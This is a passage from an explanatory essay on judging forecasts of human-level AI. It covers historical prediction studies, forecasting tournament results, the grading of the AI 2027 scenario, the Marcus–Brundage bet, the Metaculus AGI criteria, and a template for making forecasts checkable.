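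Selection can make a group look more certain than the evidence justifies. Optimists are more likely to join an AI company, and people who lose faith in the method are more likely to leave, so the staff agree partly because of who works there. Something similar probably happens to critics, because journalists looking for an opposing view will call a known sceptic, and a sceptic who changes his mind may stop getting calls.

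A company's incentive to make a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Meta stood to gain from a high position on LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. According to Sarma and colleagues, it entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation that differed substantially from the one it released. Anthropic had at least as much to gain from the Riemann proof, but that claim held up when outsiders checked it. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2028 in the same way yet, but outsiders can check some of the claims behind it, as METR did when it examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

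## Past forecasts and tests written down in advance

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. That year, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average judge would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questions. No computer could do this in 2000. People also made bold extrapolations about technology before computers existed. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal output to conclude in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

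### What 95 old predictions show

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common.

The paper tested two popular theories about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. The second is that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, which is soon enough to matter but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The predictions fit this theory better, with 34 of 95 (36%) falling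 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered at about the same distance.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity between old and recent predictions as weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding to what they learned about AI. If they had been, their estimates of the time remaining should have changed as the field advanced.

The paper's most striking finding was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that their data didn't record who was an expert. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument, and they apparently read it as a list of experts. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore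 appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Forecasters | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each percentage comes from very few predictions, but the groups clearly differ. AGI researchers chose the nearer dates twice as often as other AI researchers, perhaps because AGI research attracts optimists. The table doesn't show which group was right, because most of the dates were still in the future.

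Published predictions also overrepresent early dates, since someone who expects no human-level AI for a century has little reason to write about it. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s suggests that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for expecting poor forecasts don't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters can do neither. The paper also distinguishes progress that takes steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Its example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala thought would probably not be solved soon. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. If Hassabis is right that AGI still requires solutions to several open problems,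 its date is hard to predict for the same reason.

### Forecasts that have come due

More recent forecasters have given probabilities for specific events, which makes them easier to grade. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament that rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

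| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The specialists thought each outcome two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting specialists about AI. But the results are closely related, because they all reflect the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models. Together, they probably favor the specialists by a factor of not much more than three.

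The specialists also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the specialists' 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists may simply be optimistic about new technology, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology advances quickly.

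Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. Similarly, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that models do better than expert judgment.

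The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel may have underestimated progress again. The institute noted that Mythos Preview had almost reached the experts' end-of-2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon with more than seven months to go. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year, more than three times the experts' forecast.

The 421 people in AI Digest's survey, most of whom expected AGI early, were more accurate about benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% against an actual 81%), and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% against an actual 82%). Their errors were larger outside the benchmarks. They predicted combined annualised revenue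 of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

### How AI 2027 has done

Kokotajlo and his co-authors filled AI 2027 with dated numbers so they could grade it later. For each measure, they divide the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

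That average covers very different results. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The 65% comes from averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

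When the group graded the scenario again in August, it found progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as its working figure, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The update also reports clear misses. By mid-2026, China had not merged its AI projects, although it does in the scenario, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had hardly moved.

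Converting a pace into a date is simple. In the scenario, AI takes over programming about 21 months after publication in April 2025:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or about the end of 2027

21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months, or about August 2027

Both dates are based on the pace staying the same. In February the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its own estimate to mid-2028.

Contributors to AI 2027 had different forecasts, so a pace below 100% does not mean that all of them predicted too early a date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. He also says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine.

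AI progress may have caught up with one part of the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in February the group thought reality was well short of that path. METR's November estimate is close to the scenario's figure, with Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, but it is rough and measures something slightly different.

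### Why good benchmark forecasts say little about AGI

Superforecasters expected too little progress in 2022, and AI 2027 described too much. But we can't tell whose AGI timeline to trust from how well they predicted the latest scores. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later.

Someone can expect AGI to arrive late because she thinks test scores will rise slowly, or because she thinks high scores reveal little about how well AI can do ordinary work. Epoch AI gives the second reason as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. If both predict a score of 40% and are right, the result is no evidence for either man's date.

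The tournament supports the same conclusion, though its long-run questions were about risks rather than AGI dates. Participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of the dangers facing humanity this century. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable.

A record of predicting how benchmark gains affect the world would be more useful. AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores well but revenue poorly, which suggests they understood the tests better than the demand for what the models could do. It makes sense to give extra weight to AGI forecasters who explain how they expect scores to translate into real work and have made checkable predictions about that step. Few people have done both, so the median of many forecasts is usually a safer guide than any one person's forecast.

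### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Forecasters can make their claims easier to judge by agreeing on a test before anyone knows the result. A critic then can't dismiss the test because a machine passed it (the AI effect), and a company can't choose whichever test its new model happens to pass. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, agreed on ten tasks for a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

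If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, Brundage should take the bet only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). The real stakes are lower because both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

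A panel of judges will decide, so all ten tasks are formally open. Evidence from outside the bet gives a rough idea of where they stood in early December 2026:

| Task | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Open, with little direct evidence |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motives | Open; looks within reach, but "reliably" is the hard part |
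| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Open; invented facts are the main obstacle |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong partial evidence from Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; a single invented case would fail |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or with a non-expert user | Partial evidence; agents write long programs, but reviewers still reject much of their work |
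| Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human help | Open, with little direct evidence |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Open, with little direct evidence |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Partial evidence from the Riemann proof, but an expert steered the work |
| Convert proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check | Strong partial evidence; Astra helped to do this for OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof |

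Marcus and Brundage think that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two need an expert, and that the other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. An AI that did every task except writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays and making Nobel-level discoveries would score seven, and Brundage would lose. That supports Forrester's complaint about the standard, although Brundage agreed to those terms.

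The bet requires a single system rather than ten separate programs, though it allows modest tailoring for each task, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They later limited the mathematics task to 20 suitable papers but required success on all of them. A system that correctly converts 95% of such proofs would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while one that correctly converts 99% would pass about 82% of the time.

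Writing the list early has already been useful. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus could answer with criteria he had published before Astra existed, as AGI Society notes.

### Metaculus's eight conditions

The two AGI questions on Metaculus have much narrower tests. In each case, a single system has to meet four conditions:

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
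| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | Score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of interview-level problems on APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt |
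| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic hands or similar equipment |

Several conditions no longer work well as tests. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, is no longer held. Companies train their models on so much of the internet that they could hardly prove a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, however good it was at mathematics. MMLU's answer key contains errors, so a system that answered every question correctly would not get full marks.

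The Winograd schemas have the opposite problem. In one example, the task is to work out what "it" refers to in the statement that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. The designers thought that answering such questions would take common sense. By 2023, language models had largely mastered the schemas but still made elementary mistakes elsewhere.

These flaws affect the dates on Metaculus. A forecaster who expects capable AI in 2027 might still pick a later year for "weakly general AI" because someone must first test it on an old video game, hold a Turing test and settle the argument about training data.

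### Precise tests and human judges

A machine can pass a precise test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, more than the 30% Turing had predicted for 2000. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges excused its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge, and hardly anyone thinks it was the kind of machine Turing had in mind.

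Physical tests are harder to pass with a trick. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* includes a test in which a robot must unload a dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. Anyone could check the result with a stopwatch, but passing would show little about whether AI can do office work.

A broad test avoids this narrowness, but someone has to interpret it. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes his offer to bet against Musk and an investor's proposal to raise the stake to $10 million. The deadline has passed, but without an agreed test, supporters can point to advanced mathematics and critics to the failed café.

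Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, combines numerical thresholds with human judgment. One of his predictions concerns a system that enforces chess's touch-move rule, under which players must move a piece they have touched. Evaluators have to find the system about as reliable as a careful, knowledgeable person. It should also miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. These thresholds limit the evaluators' discretion but don't remove it.

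The choice of judge can matter as much as the test. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Anyone can check the answer, but the forecasts depend partly on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

The LEAP panel reduces that problem by letting a majority of its members decide whether AI has met the panel's definition. One eccentric member can't determine the outcome, and a company can't pass by training for a known exam. Most members can still make the same mistake or take a long time to agree, and the result will partly depend on who is still on the panel.

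### A form for the next forecast

A vague prediction can be turned into one people can check. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* specified what would count as the prediction coming true and put the chance of that at about 6%. It also credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but called for checkable milestones along the way.

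Commentators could do the same for their own forecasts by filling in seven lines. The example is invented:

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One AI system on public sale, costing no more than a human worker |
| Tasks | 200 week-long assignments from 20 office jobs, kept secret until the test |
| Comparison group | People with five years' experience in each job, given the same information |
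| Pass mark | Independent graders, who don't know which work is whose, rate the AI's work at least as good on 80% of assignments overall and 60% in every job |
| Date | 31 December 2030 |
| Probability | 35% |
| What would change my mind | In a trial at the end of 2028, an overall score below 40% would lower my probability to 15%, and one above 70% would raise it to 60% |

The last two lines have to be consistent. If a score between 40% and 70% would leave the forecaster at 35%, the possible fall of 20 points and the possible rise of 25 points must balance when weighted by their probabilities. A 25% chance of the low score and a 20% chance of the high score would balance them, since 0.25 × 20 = 0.20 × 25. If she thinks the two scores are equally likely, she should already be above 35%.
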